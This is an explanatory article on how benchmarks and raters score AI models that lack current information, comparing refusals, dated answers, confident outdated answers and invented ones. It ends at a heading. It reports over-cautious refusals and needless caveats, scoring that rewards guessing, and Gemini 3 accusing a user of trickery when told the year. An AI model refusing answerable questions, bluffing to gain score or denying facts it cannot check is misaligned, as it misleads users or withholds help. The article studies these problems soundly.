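# When an AI model lacks current information: how evaluators score admitting it, hedging and guessing

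## Knowledge cutoffs and the replies a model can give

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, which it learns to do from a very large collection of documents. Its developer stops adding to that collection some time before release, and the model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which the collection contains little or nothing. Later information, such as this morning's share price or the name of a minister who took office last week, is real-time data, which a model can get only from outside its training. Many products now fetch it with a web search, but people also ask about the present when a model has no search and must answer from its training alone.

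Evaluators score replies using benchmarks, paid raters and other language models. These methods apply different standards, so a reply that scores well under one can score poorly under another. Developers train models on some of these scores, so the standards also affect what later models write.

### The reported cutoff and the real one

Developers usually publish a cutoff date, and some publish two. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, for a model released in September 2026, lists both a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". Both are June 2026, but the two dates can differ. People go on writing about an event for years, so training data tends to cover the last months before a cutoff thinly, and a model may be trained on documents from those months but still have little information about them.

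Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured how large the gap can get. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and checked which month's wording a model predicted best, which they call the model's effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019. The researchers traced this to the training data, which they were able to search. Developers build these collections largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a crawl from 2023 still holds many old versions of pages, some going back to 2016. Filters meant to remove duplicates miss copies that differ by a few characters, so old versions accumulate. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data predated 2023.

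Quizzing a model gives a second measure that also works on closed models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked each of several dozen models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, told them to write "I don't know" when they didn't know, and looked for the dates at which the answers got abruptly worse.

| Model | Developer's date | Date the model gives when asked | Where its answers get worse |
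|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model's own statement of its cutoff is unreliable and usually too early. No single date describes the limit of Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge. It refused 29% of questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those about events from then up to December 2024, and 95% of those about later events. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that these steps reflect separate stages of training.

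*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, and treats the release date as the only firm upper limit. A test question about an event just after the cutoff may therefore have an answer that the model has seen.

### Why a model may not know today's date

A model's weights stay the same as time passes, so even an exact record of its cutoff would not show how long ago that was. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated the year a model treats as the present. They gave it the words "In 1960 there", then the same phrase with other years, and noted where the most likely next word switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Across 13 models without chat training, the switch came within about ten months of the data cutoff on average.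 When asked directly, chat-trained models also named a year close to the end of their training data.

The usual remedy is to put the date in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* page describes this for Claude's website and mobile apps, and says that updates to those prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. Programmers who use the API have to supply the date themselves if they want the model to have it.

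Telling a model the current date helps only in part. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained a small model to read a line stating the date, then tried 351 different years. The model repeated the stated year 94.6% of the time but changed its verb tenses to match in only 1.7% of cases. The best of the other models they tried did so in 53%. They tested only grammar, so their results don't show how far the same problem affects answers about prices or office-holders.

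Two examples suggest that a model may reject facts that postdate its training data. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that Google's Gemini 3, with training data only through 2024 and no internet connection, responded with accusations of trickery when told it was 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows system prompts closely, points to a line in Claude 4.6's system prompt stating that Donald Trump was the current president. Without that line, the model would deny that he was. Anthropic dropped it for version 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

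### How fast the answer changes

The cutoff matters more for some questions than for others. *FRESHLLMS* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) sorts questions by whether the answer practically never changes, changes over several years, or changes within a year. It leaves out questions whose answers are likely to change more than once a week.

Queen Elizabeth II's favourite breed of dog belongs to the never-changing group, so a model that has learned it can keep giving the same answer. The number of car models Tesla offers changes slowly, and nine months after the cutoff the last known figure is probably still right, though the model can't check. The last known answer for Brad Pitt's most recent film goes out of date within a year or so, and its usefulness depends on whether the model gives a date with it. Share prices and live scores change by the minute. A model can know roughly what range a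 figure used to fall in and where to look it up, but the last figure in its training data is nearly useless as an answer.

Models can often recognise whether a question's answer changes over time. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) labelled 4,757 questions by whether the answer is stable, then asked 12 models to do the same. The best general-purpose model scored 0.875, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.637. But the models' uncertainty while answering was only weakly related to whether the answer changes, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.35. A model may therefore correctly label a question as one whose answer changes and still answer it almost as confidently as one whose answer is stable.

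### One question, five replies

Take a model with a cutoff of March 2026 and no web search. In December 2026 a user asks it who heads Velmora Freight, an invented company. A was chief executive in March, and the training data records this. B has since taken over. The model could reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I don't have current information about who heads Velmora Freight." |
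| Refusal with a pointer | "I don't have current information about that. The company's website will list its present chief executive." |
| Dated answer | "As of March 2026, the chief executive was A. This may have changed since." |
| Undated answer | "The chief executive of Velmora Freight is A." |
| Invented answer | "The chief executive of Velmora Freight is C." (C has never held the post.) |

None of the five replies names B, which the model could do only by a lucky guess. The dated and undated answers give the same name, but only the undated one makes a false statement. Graders call any reply they count as not answering an abstention, but they differ on which replies count. Almost all of them count the two refusals as abstentions. The dated answer is the one they disagree about.

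### Three ways of being wrong

The names A and C are equally wrong for a user who needs B, but the two errors arise in different ways. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) aims to distinguish such errors. The researchers used Wikidata, a public database that records who held a post and when, to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners. Each question concerns a particular year between 2010 and 2026, and the researchers compared every answer with the full list of past and present holders.

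For facts that changed after a model's cutoff, they separate three kinds of wrong answer:

- *Stale recall* names someone who had already left before the cutoff. Llama-2, with a cutoff of September 2022, gave Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. For Velmora Freight this would be A's predecessor.
- An *obsolete-current* answer was right at the cutoff and a successor has since made it wrong. Llama-2 named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the office. The undated answer "A" belongs here.
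- *Confabulation* matches nobody on the list, as with C.

Confabulation was the most common of the three in all six models tested. The study's counts add up to 2,139 confabulations, 454 stale recalls and 396 obsolete-current answers. But the models were small, with nine billion parameters at most. An answer can also fail to match because Wikidata lacks a name or spells it differently, so some answers counted as confabulations may not be invented. The procedure also classifies an answer by name alone whenever it finds one, so a dated answer that mentions A would be put in the same category as the undated answer.

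The researchers next asked whether a model's internal state differs between recalling an old fact and making one up. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the network as the answer begins, to separate stale recall from confabulation. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. Scores for the six models ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.96. Qwen-2.5 had the lowest score, but it produced only 18 stale recalls, so that score has a wide margin of error. The researchers did not give the probe any obsolete-current answers, so they did not test whether it could tell "A" from "C" in the Velmora case, which is the distinction a user would most often need.

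A second probe had the harder task of detecting whether the fact had changed since the cutoff. It scored 0.80 to 0.93, while existing methods that rely on a model's confidence, consistency or apparent truthfulness stayed near chance, averaging 0.49 to 0.56. The model has no data on changes after its cutoff, but some posts change hands faster than others, which explains part of the probe's success. A forecast from past turnover alone reached only 0.71 on questions where the probe reached 0.91, and Elbadry and colleagues do not establish which parts of training supply the rest. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of answers missed 55% of the stale recalls, so a confident tone does not show a grader that the information is current.

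### How a reply gets a grade, and what the grade does

In the oldest method, a grader checks each reply against an answer key. Pęzik and colleagues give 0, 1 or 2 points for agreement with the key and count refusals in a separate pass. For Velmora Freight, the key lists B, and someone has to update it when B leaves. If only the right name earns points, all five replies score zero. Their scores differ only if the benchmark adds a rule for abstentions or a penalty for errors.

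Evaluators can collect human preferences without an answer key. A rater sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one, or scores each. The rater may not know who runs Velmora Freight and may not look it up. If so, they judge the replies by how helpful, clear or trustworthy they seem.

An AI judge is a language model that does either of these jobs at far lower cost. It can be quite reliable when it has an answer key. The judge in *LLMLagBench* agreed with two human annotators on 500 questions at 0.81 and 0.83, on a chance-corrected scale with a maximum of 1. But it still makes mistakes. The boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that if a model asked for the date replies that he is alive, the judge could score the reply highly because it sounds reasonable. A judge without a key is also limited by its own cutoff. If its data also end in March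 2026, it would mark "A" correct.

Grades become a training signal in two main ways. With an answer key, a developer can have the model attempt a question many times and make the higher-scoring attempts more probable. With preferences, the developer usually first trains a reward model, which learns from many pairwise choices to give any reply a score *r*. The standard formula ties scores to choices:

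P(raters choose *x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

A gap of one point means that raters pick the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce replies with high scores, normally with a limit on how far it can move from the original model. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. All these methods are called preference-based training, and they learn only from the raters' choices. If raters who have not looked up Velmora Freight tend to pick the undated answer over the bare refusal, training makes the undated answer more likely, and the score does not reflect the fact that B had the job.

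## Arguments for declining, for guessing and for a dated answer

Any rule for scoring the five replies depends on a view of which one the model should give. Some people want a model to decline to answer when it cannot verify the answer. Others want its best estimate, because most facts stay true and a refusal withholds useful information. A compromise is to give the last known answer with its date.

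Three questions show the differences. In December 2026, users put them to the model with the March 2026 cutoff, which has no search. One user asks who heads Velmora Freight, another asks for the current price of gold, and a third gives the batch number of a blood pressure tablet and asks whether the maker has recalled it.

### Declining whatever the model cannot verify

The model produces "A" as fluently in December as it did in March, and Pletenev and colleagues found that its uncertainty is a poor guide to whether an answer changes. A user who sees a plausible name has no reason to doubt it, while a user who gets a refusal knows they still have to look for the answer.

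The argument is stronger when the model acts on its own answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) make it in *Designing for Doubt* for agents, meaning models that use tools to edit records, send messages or make payments. In one example, a user tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without specifying which Sarah or how much, and an agent that goes ahead has to invent the missing details. An agent that emails a contract to Velmora's chief executive has the same problem if it fills in A's name from memory. The paper contrasts this with chatbots, whose errors it describes as visible and easy to correct. That seems to overstate how visible chatbot errors are, because an outdated name doesn't look like an error.

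Declining works well for the gold price, where the last known figure is nearly useless and the user can find the current one in seconds. It also works for the recall, since giving no answer is better than wrongly saying there is no recall. It works less well for Velmora Freight. The model can give a name that is probably still right, and if it is wrong, a user who searched for A would soon find the news of A's departure.

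Taken literally, the rule would also stop the model from answering almost any question. Without a search, it can't verify even Queen Elizabeth II's favourite breed of dog. Anyone who defends declining therefore has to exempt facts that rarely change. To apply that exemption, the model must estimate how likely each fact is to have changed, and it could use the same estimate to answer.

### Giving the best estimate

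Suppose chief executives stay for five years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The chance that A still has the job nine months after the cutoff is then e^(−0.75/5), or about 86%. A model that always declines such questions therefore withholds a right answer about six times in seven. At Velmora Freight the guess is wrong, but the model has no data that would show this, and it is fairer to judge the policy of guessing by its results across many companies. A colleague asked the same question will usually also just give a name, without mentioning when they last checked.

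On the same assumption, the chance that A still holds the post falls to 55% after three years, so the model needs today's date to estimate it well.

Without current data, a model can at best give a rough range for the price of gold. That is enough to judge whether a one-kilogram bar costs more than a car, but it doesn't help someone who is selling a gold ring that day.

The recall is the hardest case for this view. Makers recall only a small share of batches, so "no, there is no recall" is very likely to be right, but it is still a bad answer from a model with no current data. If the reply is right, the user keeps taking tablets they would have taken anyway, but if it is wrong, they take a faulty drug and have stopped looking for the warning. A high chance of being right doesn't justify a guess by itself, because the more harm an error would do, the higher that chance needs to be.

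### Giving the last known answer with its date

A dated answer such as "As of March 2026, the chief executive was A" stays true even if someone else runs the company by December. It also lets the user decide whether to accept a nine-month-old answer or check for a newer one. The user is best placed to decide because they know why they want the name, and prompts usually don't include the reason.

The date has to be right, however. Models often misstate their own cutoffs, and their information about a small company may be much older than the cutoff. If the last document about Velmora Freight in the training data dates from 2024, "as of March 2026" is a guess. If A's predecessor was still in charge in 2024, the model may give the predecessor's name with a March 2026 date, and the answer is then false. "The latest information I have, possibly from 2024" would be safer, if the model can estimate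 how old its information is.

A dated gold price is accurate but doesn't help the person selling a ring. For the recall question, the value of a dated answer depends on the training data. If they include a January 2026 recall of that batch, the model should report it with the date, since declining would withhold a warning that probably still applies. If they include no recall, "as of March 2026, I know of none" is true but may mislead. The user could take it as reassurance, even though the training data include nothing from the last nine months and may lack earlier notices as well. In that case, the model should instead say that it can't check recalls and name the drug regulator's list.

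### The same question from different users

The best reply also changes with the person asking. Four users might put the Velmora question to the same model:

| Who asks | Cost of a wrong name | Chance to check | Reply that suits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone settling a friendly argument | Almost none | Easy, but they won't bother | Dated answer, though an undated one does little harm |
| A salesperson writing a letter | Embarrassment | Easy | Dated answer that also mentions the company's website |
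| An agent about to send a contract | High | No person will see the name first | No name until the agent has checked or asked |
| An engineer who has turned search off and knows the cutoff | Low | Easy | Undated answer, since they can supply the date themselves |

When an answer is easy to check, a wrong one does less harm if the user checks it, but a refusal does less harm too. Ease of checking therefore doesn't by itself favour answering or declining. The gold price is easy to look up, which is one reason declining to give it does so little harm.

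How a user interprets an undated answer depends on what they know about the model. An engineer who knows that its training data ends in March reads "The chief executive is A" as a statement about March, but a newcomer who assumes that the chatbot looks things up reads it as current. The model often can't distinguish between these users. Omitting the date misleads the newcomer, which is worse than giving the engineer an extra second of reading. That is a good reason to date answers by default for facts that change every few years.

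### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes its intentions for its models, OpenAI (2025) ranked the possible outcomes when a model is unsure. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

The two refusals to the Velmora question fall in the middle of this ranking. The undated "A" and the invented "C" tie for last, since the ranking doesn't separate outdated answers from invented ones. The dated answer ranks below a refusal if it is read as a hedged wrong answer about December, but above one if it is read as a correct statement about March.

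The ranking also depends on whether a reply turned out to be right, which the model doesn't yet know when choosing how to reply. OpenAI didn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one above it, so a developer could train a very cautious model or a rather bold one and claim to follow the same ranking.

The surrounding text gives more direction. OpenAI advised expressing uncertainty whenever this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and more explicitly where a wrong answer could do serious harm. It listed information that has gone out of date since the knowledge cutoff as one cause of uncertainty. It also marked sample replies as acceptable or as violations:

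| Question | Acceptable | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the population of Paraguay? | A web search, then an estimate dated January 2025 | The 2022 census figure, given as the population "currently" |
| Who is on the Giants' roster? | A San Francisco list headed "As of August 2023", for a known San Francisco fan | The same list when the model doesn't know which Giants the user means |
| What is the MD5 hash of "gremlin"? (a code that software computes from a text) | Admitting uncertainty and recommending a tool that computes it | A wrong code, with or without "I believe" |
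| What is the pill in this blurry photo for? | Asking for the name on the label | "I can't answer that", or a guess that it is ibuprofen |

The rejected Paraguay reply gave the census year but also presented the figure as current, so including a date evidently wasn't enough. The accepted reply used a search, so the example doesn't show what a model should do without one. The Giants example is more relevant to that question, because OpenAI accepted a dated list with no further warning. But that example is about ambiguous questions, so it is weak evidence of a policy on old information.

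OpenAI also treated needless hedging as a fault. The MD5 hash of "hello" appears widely online, and OpenAI marked a correct answer that began "If I remember correctly" as having minor issues. The company recommended round figures or ranges for numbers that a model is unsure of, which would suit the user asking about the gold bar.

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least three times since then. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed guidance meant for models that came before reasoning models. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes reorganising the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises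 as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This value counts against the undated and invented answers, but both refusals and the dated answer satisfy it equally well, so it doesn't help a model choose among them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in hard cases. He also notes that the provisions OpenAI calls guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override without an explicit instruction. The October 2025 advice on uncertainty was a guideline.

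Anthropic gives more specific instructions about old information. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that reproduces the model's English system prompt, includes the version of 9 November 2026. In that version, Anthropic puts Claude's reliable cutoff at the end of May 2026 and tells it to answer like "a highly informed individual in May 2026" who is talking to someone on today's date. Claude should give a dated answer to questions about current events and officeholders, stating its "most recent pre-cutoff information", noting that this may be outdated and pointing to web search.

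The prompt also instructs Claude to neither confirm nor deny an event after May 2026 if a user mentions it and Claude can't look it up. So if a user writes that B now runs Velmora Freight, Claude should not argue that A still does.

Anthropic asks Claude for a dated answer about officeholders, where an error does less harm, but not about doses of children's over-the-counter medicines. If Claude can't find the product's label, it should not give a dose "from memory" and should direct the parent to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The stated reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler.

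The prompt has no specific rule for prices or drug recalls. Claude should flag anything that newer information could supersede and recommend a search, but Claude has to judge whether to also quote a gold price from May and when the cutoff is "relevant" enough to mention. Anthropic also has a constitution for Claude, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. That emphasis leaves the choice between two honest replies more open than a written rule does. Companies that use the API have to supply the instruction about officeholders themselves, as they do with the date.

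### Whether users stop reading disclaimers

A common objection to dated answers is that people learn to ignore warnings they see all the time. Suppose a model adds "this may have changed" to every reply, and one reply in fifty is outdated. A user who checked every reply would find one error in every fifty checks. Few people would keep that up, and someone who has learned to skip the warning will also skip it when the question is about a recalled drug.

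This is a good argument against putting the same warning on everything. It is weaker against a model that adds a date only when the answer is likely to change, and models are fairly good at recognising such questions. Under the assumption above about chief executives, about one answer in seven would be outdated after nine months. A user who checked only that kind of answer would find errors much more often than one who checked every answer, and would have more reason to keep checking.

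A general warning at the end of a reply is easy to skip and doesn't show how old the information is. A phrase such as "as of March 2026" next to the name gives the date where readers will see it even if they don't finish the reply.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to cut down on caveats. In the prompt that asks for a note on outdated information, Anthropic also tells Claude to keep disclaimers brief and spend most of the reply on the main answer. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and credited user feedback for the change.

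That feedback is evidence that caveats annoy people, but not that people ignore them, since a user can find a warning tiresome and still act on it. A developer that relies on complaints or users' votes will also tend to hear more about unnecessary warnings than about missing ones, because users notice an unneeded caveat at once but may never find out that a name they were given is outdated.

### Constructive abstention

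The refusal with a pointer is also called constructive abstention. Of the five replies in the Velmora example, it is the only one that leads the user to B, through its sentence about the company's website. A pointer also weakens the complaint that refusals waste what the model knows, because it uses the model's knowledge of where to look, which usually stays accurate longer than the fact itself. For example, a regulator may update its list of recalls every week but keep it in the same place for years.

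Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a stricter version for agents, called informed abstention. The agent must stop before its next action and identify exactly what is missing. It then asks the user, runs one limited check or hands the task to a person. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing these pauses from outside the model blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. Usability was 75% to 92% in scenarios where the agent had authorisation, so the safeguard also hindered some legitimate work.

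Those figures are about actions and can't be applied directly to answers. But the requirement that an agent identify what information is missing suits a chatbot just as well. A user who reads "I have no information about Velmora Freight after March 2026" knows what to look for, unlike one who reads only "I can't answer that".

Pointers to other sources can go out of date too. Anthropic instructs Claude to refer people with eating disorders to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline, because the one run by another organisation, NEDA, has permanently closed. A model that relied on older training data could send a person in distress to the closed helpline. Other pointers are too vague to be useful. For example, "check a reliable source" adds almost nothing to a bare refusal.

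A model can also give a dated answer and say where to check for a current one, as Anthropic asks Claude to do for officeholders. Declining to answer and only saying where to check is better only where the old answer would itself do harm, as with the unrecorded recall or an uncertain dose for a child.

Graders don't necessarily give extra credit to a refusal that helps the user find the answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asks models for three facts about a person, company or other subject and gives one point for each correct fact. It also gives one point to any reply that refuses, deflects the question or admits to not recognising the subject. A refusal that tells the user exactly where to find the answer therefore scores the same as a reply that deflects the question.

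## How answer-key benchmarks grade refusals and outdated answers

The answer key for the Velmora Freight question lists B, so a reply that says A or C runs the company is wrong. But two of the five replies name nobody, and the dated answer says only that A ran the company in March. The key alone doesn't determine how to score those three. Benchmark designers have added conflicting rules for such replies.

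### Credit only for the current answer

Vu and colleagues give credit only for current answers in their 600-question benchmark, FreshQA. At release, a quarter of the questions had answers that never change, a quarter had answers that change slowly, and a quarter had answers that change fast. The last quarter contained a false premise, which the model had to point out. The researchers made more than 50,000 judgements by hand and graded each reply in two modes. Relaxed mode requires only the main answer to be right, while strict mode requires every statement in the reply to be true and up to date, so even a small made-up detail loses the credit.

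Both modes require a "confident and definitive answer", or a reply that makes the right answer obvious. One question asked how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner would spend in a Russian prison, although Russia had released her in 2022. A model replied that it had no information to suggest she was in a Russian prison. This was true and hinted at the problem with the question, but it received no credit in either mode. Approximate figures usually fail as well. For example, "over 20" was marked wrong when the answer key listed 25 books for a novelist.

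In strict mode, a warning about the knowledge cutoff is acceptable only if the fact has evidently not changed. Vu and colleagues give two examples, both beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff date in September 2021". One reply named Ali Daei as the first footballer to score 100 international goals, and it passed because the answer can't change. The other correctly gave the number of United Nations members as 193, but it failed in strict mode because it left unclear whether the figure was current.

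If A still ran Velmora Freight in December, the undated answer would earn credit in both modes. The dated answer would earn it only in relaxed mode, because companies do replace their chief executives. If B had taken over, neither answer would earn credit. So under FreshQA's rules, adding a date and a warning can lower the score but not raise it.

In the first results, from April 2023, GPT-4 scored 46.4% in relaxed mode and 28.6% in strict mode. Vu and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to refusals and to outdated answers, many of which opened with the cutoff date. Refusals get no credit in either mode, so they can't explain the difference, but answers that open with the cutoff date can. On questions whose answers change slowly, GPT-4 scored only 4.0% in strict mode, against 15.2% for the older GPT-3.5, probably because GPT-4 attached a cutoff warning to answers that were still right.

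GPT-4 also refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, while ChatGPT refused 16%. Each refusal scored zero, the same as an invented answer, so GPT-4's accuracy score doesn't show how often it refused. Readers know this only because the researchers reported refusal rates separately. Those rates describe models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones.

### Newer scores on the same questions

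Models now do much better on FreshQA, even without a search tool. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested several models on a recent version of FreshQA with no internet access. Gemini 3 Pro answered 74.3% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the fast-changing ones, at 47.4%. These figures aren't comparable with the strict scores from 2023, because the grading prompt that Zhang and colleagues describe accepts a correct answer even if it is hedged.

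A model without current data can do this well because many answers change slowly or predictably, and some change back. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the latest winner when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, so a model trained in 2021 could give its old answer and be right.

Zhang and colleagues wrote their own questions from recent news to make this harder, and the same models answered only 10% to 21.5% of them correctly without a search. Some of the correct answers were educated guesses, which get the same credit as knowledge when graded against an answer key. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock in 2025, for example, many leading models correctly inferred that it was the CIA from the agency's history of covert operations abroad.

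In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the 49 FreshQA questions that have fast-changing answers and require combining several facts. With high reasoning effort, the model answered 69.4% correctly without search and 85.7% with it. At a lower reasoning setting and without search, it answered 44.9% correctly. The model's knowledge cutoff is the end of August 2025. Thirty-three of the questions concern 2025 and none concerns 2026, so its training data probably contained many of the answers.

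Hu and colleagues also told each model to reply "with only the final answer" and to treat words such as "currently" as referring to a stated year. A model that follows those instructions has to name someone or decline, and can't give a dated answer with a warning. The scores measure how often models know or guess the answer, and show almost nothing about how those models would word a reply to a user.

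People often use FreshQA to compare search tools. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on 500 FreshQA questions, all five models tested were most accurate with their built-in search.

### Making abstention the right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reuses FreshQA's questions but reverses the marking. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions, to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Some questions have no known answer, some leave out necessary details, and some concern facts that may have changed since training.

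To find questions of the last kind, the researchers compared FreshQA's answer key from 28 October 2024 with the one from 18 December 2024. They chose the dates so that the second key was later than the cutoff of every model they tested. They labelled questions whose answers differed between the keys as ones on which a model should abstain, and expected it to answer the rest.

Their definition of abstention covers any reply that refrains from answering directly, including one that communicates "uncertainty or caveats". For facts that change, the AI judge's instructions specifically count a statement that the model lacks real-time updates, or an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff, as abstention. If B had taken over Velmora Freight between the two keys, both refusals and the dated answer would therefore be correct, while the undated and invented answers would be failures to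 abstain.

Under the same instructions, the judge must ignore whether the answer is accurate. "As of March 2026, the chief executive was C. This may have changed since" would also count as a correct abstention, although C never had the job. AbstentionBench tests whether a model signals doubt, so it can't distinguish a dated answer from a made-up one with a disclaimer.

The main score is recall, the share of questions labelled for abstention on which the model did abstain. On the FreshQA questions, models with higher accuracy tended to have lower recall, meaning they were more likely to answer directly when their information was out of date. On school mathematics problems with missing information, however, more accurate models were better at abstaining.

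This is a correlation across models from early 2025 or before, and it doesn't show that gaining knowledge makes a model overconfident. The pattern may arise because a model that knows more can produce a plausible name for more questions. Differences in training could also explain it, and Kirichenko and colleagues tested several training stages separately.

The labels can wrongly penalize careful models, because the two keys are only about seven weeks apart and every model gets the same labels. For example, if an office changed hands in spring 2024, a model with a December 2023 cutoff has only the old holder in its training data. Both keys list the new holder, so the question is labeled as one to answer. If the model admits that its information may be outdated, the response is marked as a needless abstention. This lowers the model's precision, the share of its abstentions that the labels call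 for, but doesn't change its recall.

The labels also depend on events the model couldn't know about. The model has the same March information about Velmora Freight whether A left in the autumn or stayed, so it should word its December reply the same way in both cases. Yet AbstentionBench counts the dated answer as correct if A left and as needless if A stayed.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, avoid part of this problem by asking about things that didn't exist at the cutoff. They wrote 300 questions about features that documentation of the video game Minecraft covered only after March 2025, and 700 about older ones. One of the new features was copper horse armour, which gives four armour points. A model that had never encountered it could reply in three ways:

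| Reply about copper horse armour | Grade |
|---|---|
| The available text doesn't say, and lists only other materials | Correct abstention |
| The item isn't recognised in the game, so it gives 0 points | Premise denial |
| It gives 8 points | Unsupported answer |

Only the first kind counts towards the score. In the Velmora example, a model would deny the premise by telling a user who mentions B that B isn't the chief executive. A loose grader could easily mistake that reply for an abstention, because it contains a "no" and doesn't answer the question asked.

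Whether newer models appear to be improving depends partly on which replies the grader accepts as admitting missing knowledge. Under a stricter count that excluded replies denying the question's premise, Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between a model's release date and how often it admitted missing knowledge. That finding changed when they also counted those replies as abstentions.

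### A separate grade for not answering

OpenAI's SimpleQA has a grade for refusals that is neither right nor wrong. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 short questions and defined three grades:

- *Correct* means that the reply fully contains the answer in the key and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect* means that the reply contradicts the key in any way, even with a hedge.
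- *Not attempted* means that the reply doesn't fully give the answer but doesn't contradict it either.

The grader is a language model, and its prompt includes worked examples about the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that names Malia and Sasha but adds "I'm not sure" is graded correct. A reply that says one child may be called James is graded incorrect, even though it recommends checking and warns that the model may lack the most current information. "I don't know" is graded "not attempted", as is a reply that says the model can't answer without researching the web. Wei and colleagues also give this grade to a reply that suggests the user browse the internet, so a refusal that suggests where to look is graded the same as one that doesn't.

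A right name is graded correct and a wrong name incorrect, whether or not the model hedges. Vague numbers are an exception. If the figure in the answer key is 120,000, "100,000" is graded incorrect but "around 100,000" is graded not attempted. A model that knows a figure only roughly can therefore avoid an error by giving a loose estimate.

The dated answer about Velmora Freight doesn't fit this scheme. By the definitions, it should be graded "not attempted", because it leaves out B, and saying that A was chief executive in March doesn't contradict the fact that B is chief executive in December. But it closely resembles the example about James, which names the wrong person and warns that the information may be old. Unlike the person named there, A did have the job, and none of the worked examples covers a name that used to be right.

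SimpleQA did not need to cover outdated answers because Wei and colleagues accepted only questions whose answers shouldn't change and which were answerable by the end of 2023. They also banned questions with "as of 2023" added, which they considered contrived. These rules exclude a question about Velmora's current chief executive.

The grading prompt has also been used on other questions, however. Zhang and colleagues used it for recent news, though they also tried to exclude answers that might change. *Cortex* (2026) uses a shortened version with the same three grades but no worked examples. Its "not attempted" grade covers a reply that "says it does not know, refuses to answer, or is too vague", and the accompanying description adds uncertainty. A judge using this version could reasonably grade the dated answer "not attempted", so two papers that report SimpleQA-style grades can grade the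 same reply differently.

The three grades separate wrong answers from unattempted questions, which accuracy alone does not. In the original tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and did not attempt 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt 35.0%. Across the 4,326 questions, Claude gave over a thousand fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o and about 400 fewer right ones.

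Wei and colleagues score a model by the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions it answers correctly, and the share it answers correctly among those it attempts. GPT-4o still scored higher than Claude, 38.4 to 35.0, because refusing instead of answering wrongly raises only the second figure. Wei and colleagues note that this score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure of being right, and they suggest a fixed penalty for errors as an alternative.

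### Taking points off for wrong answers

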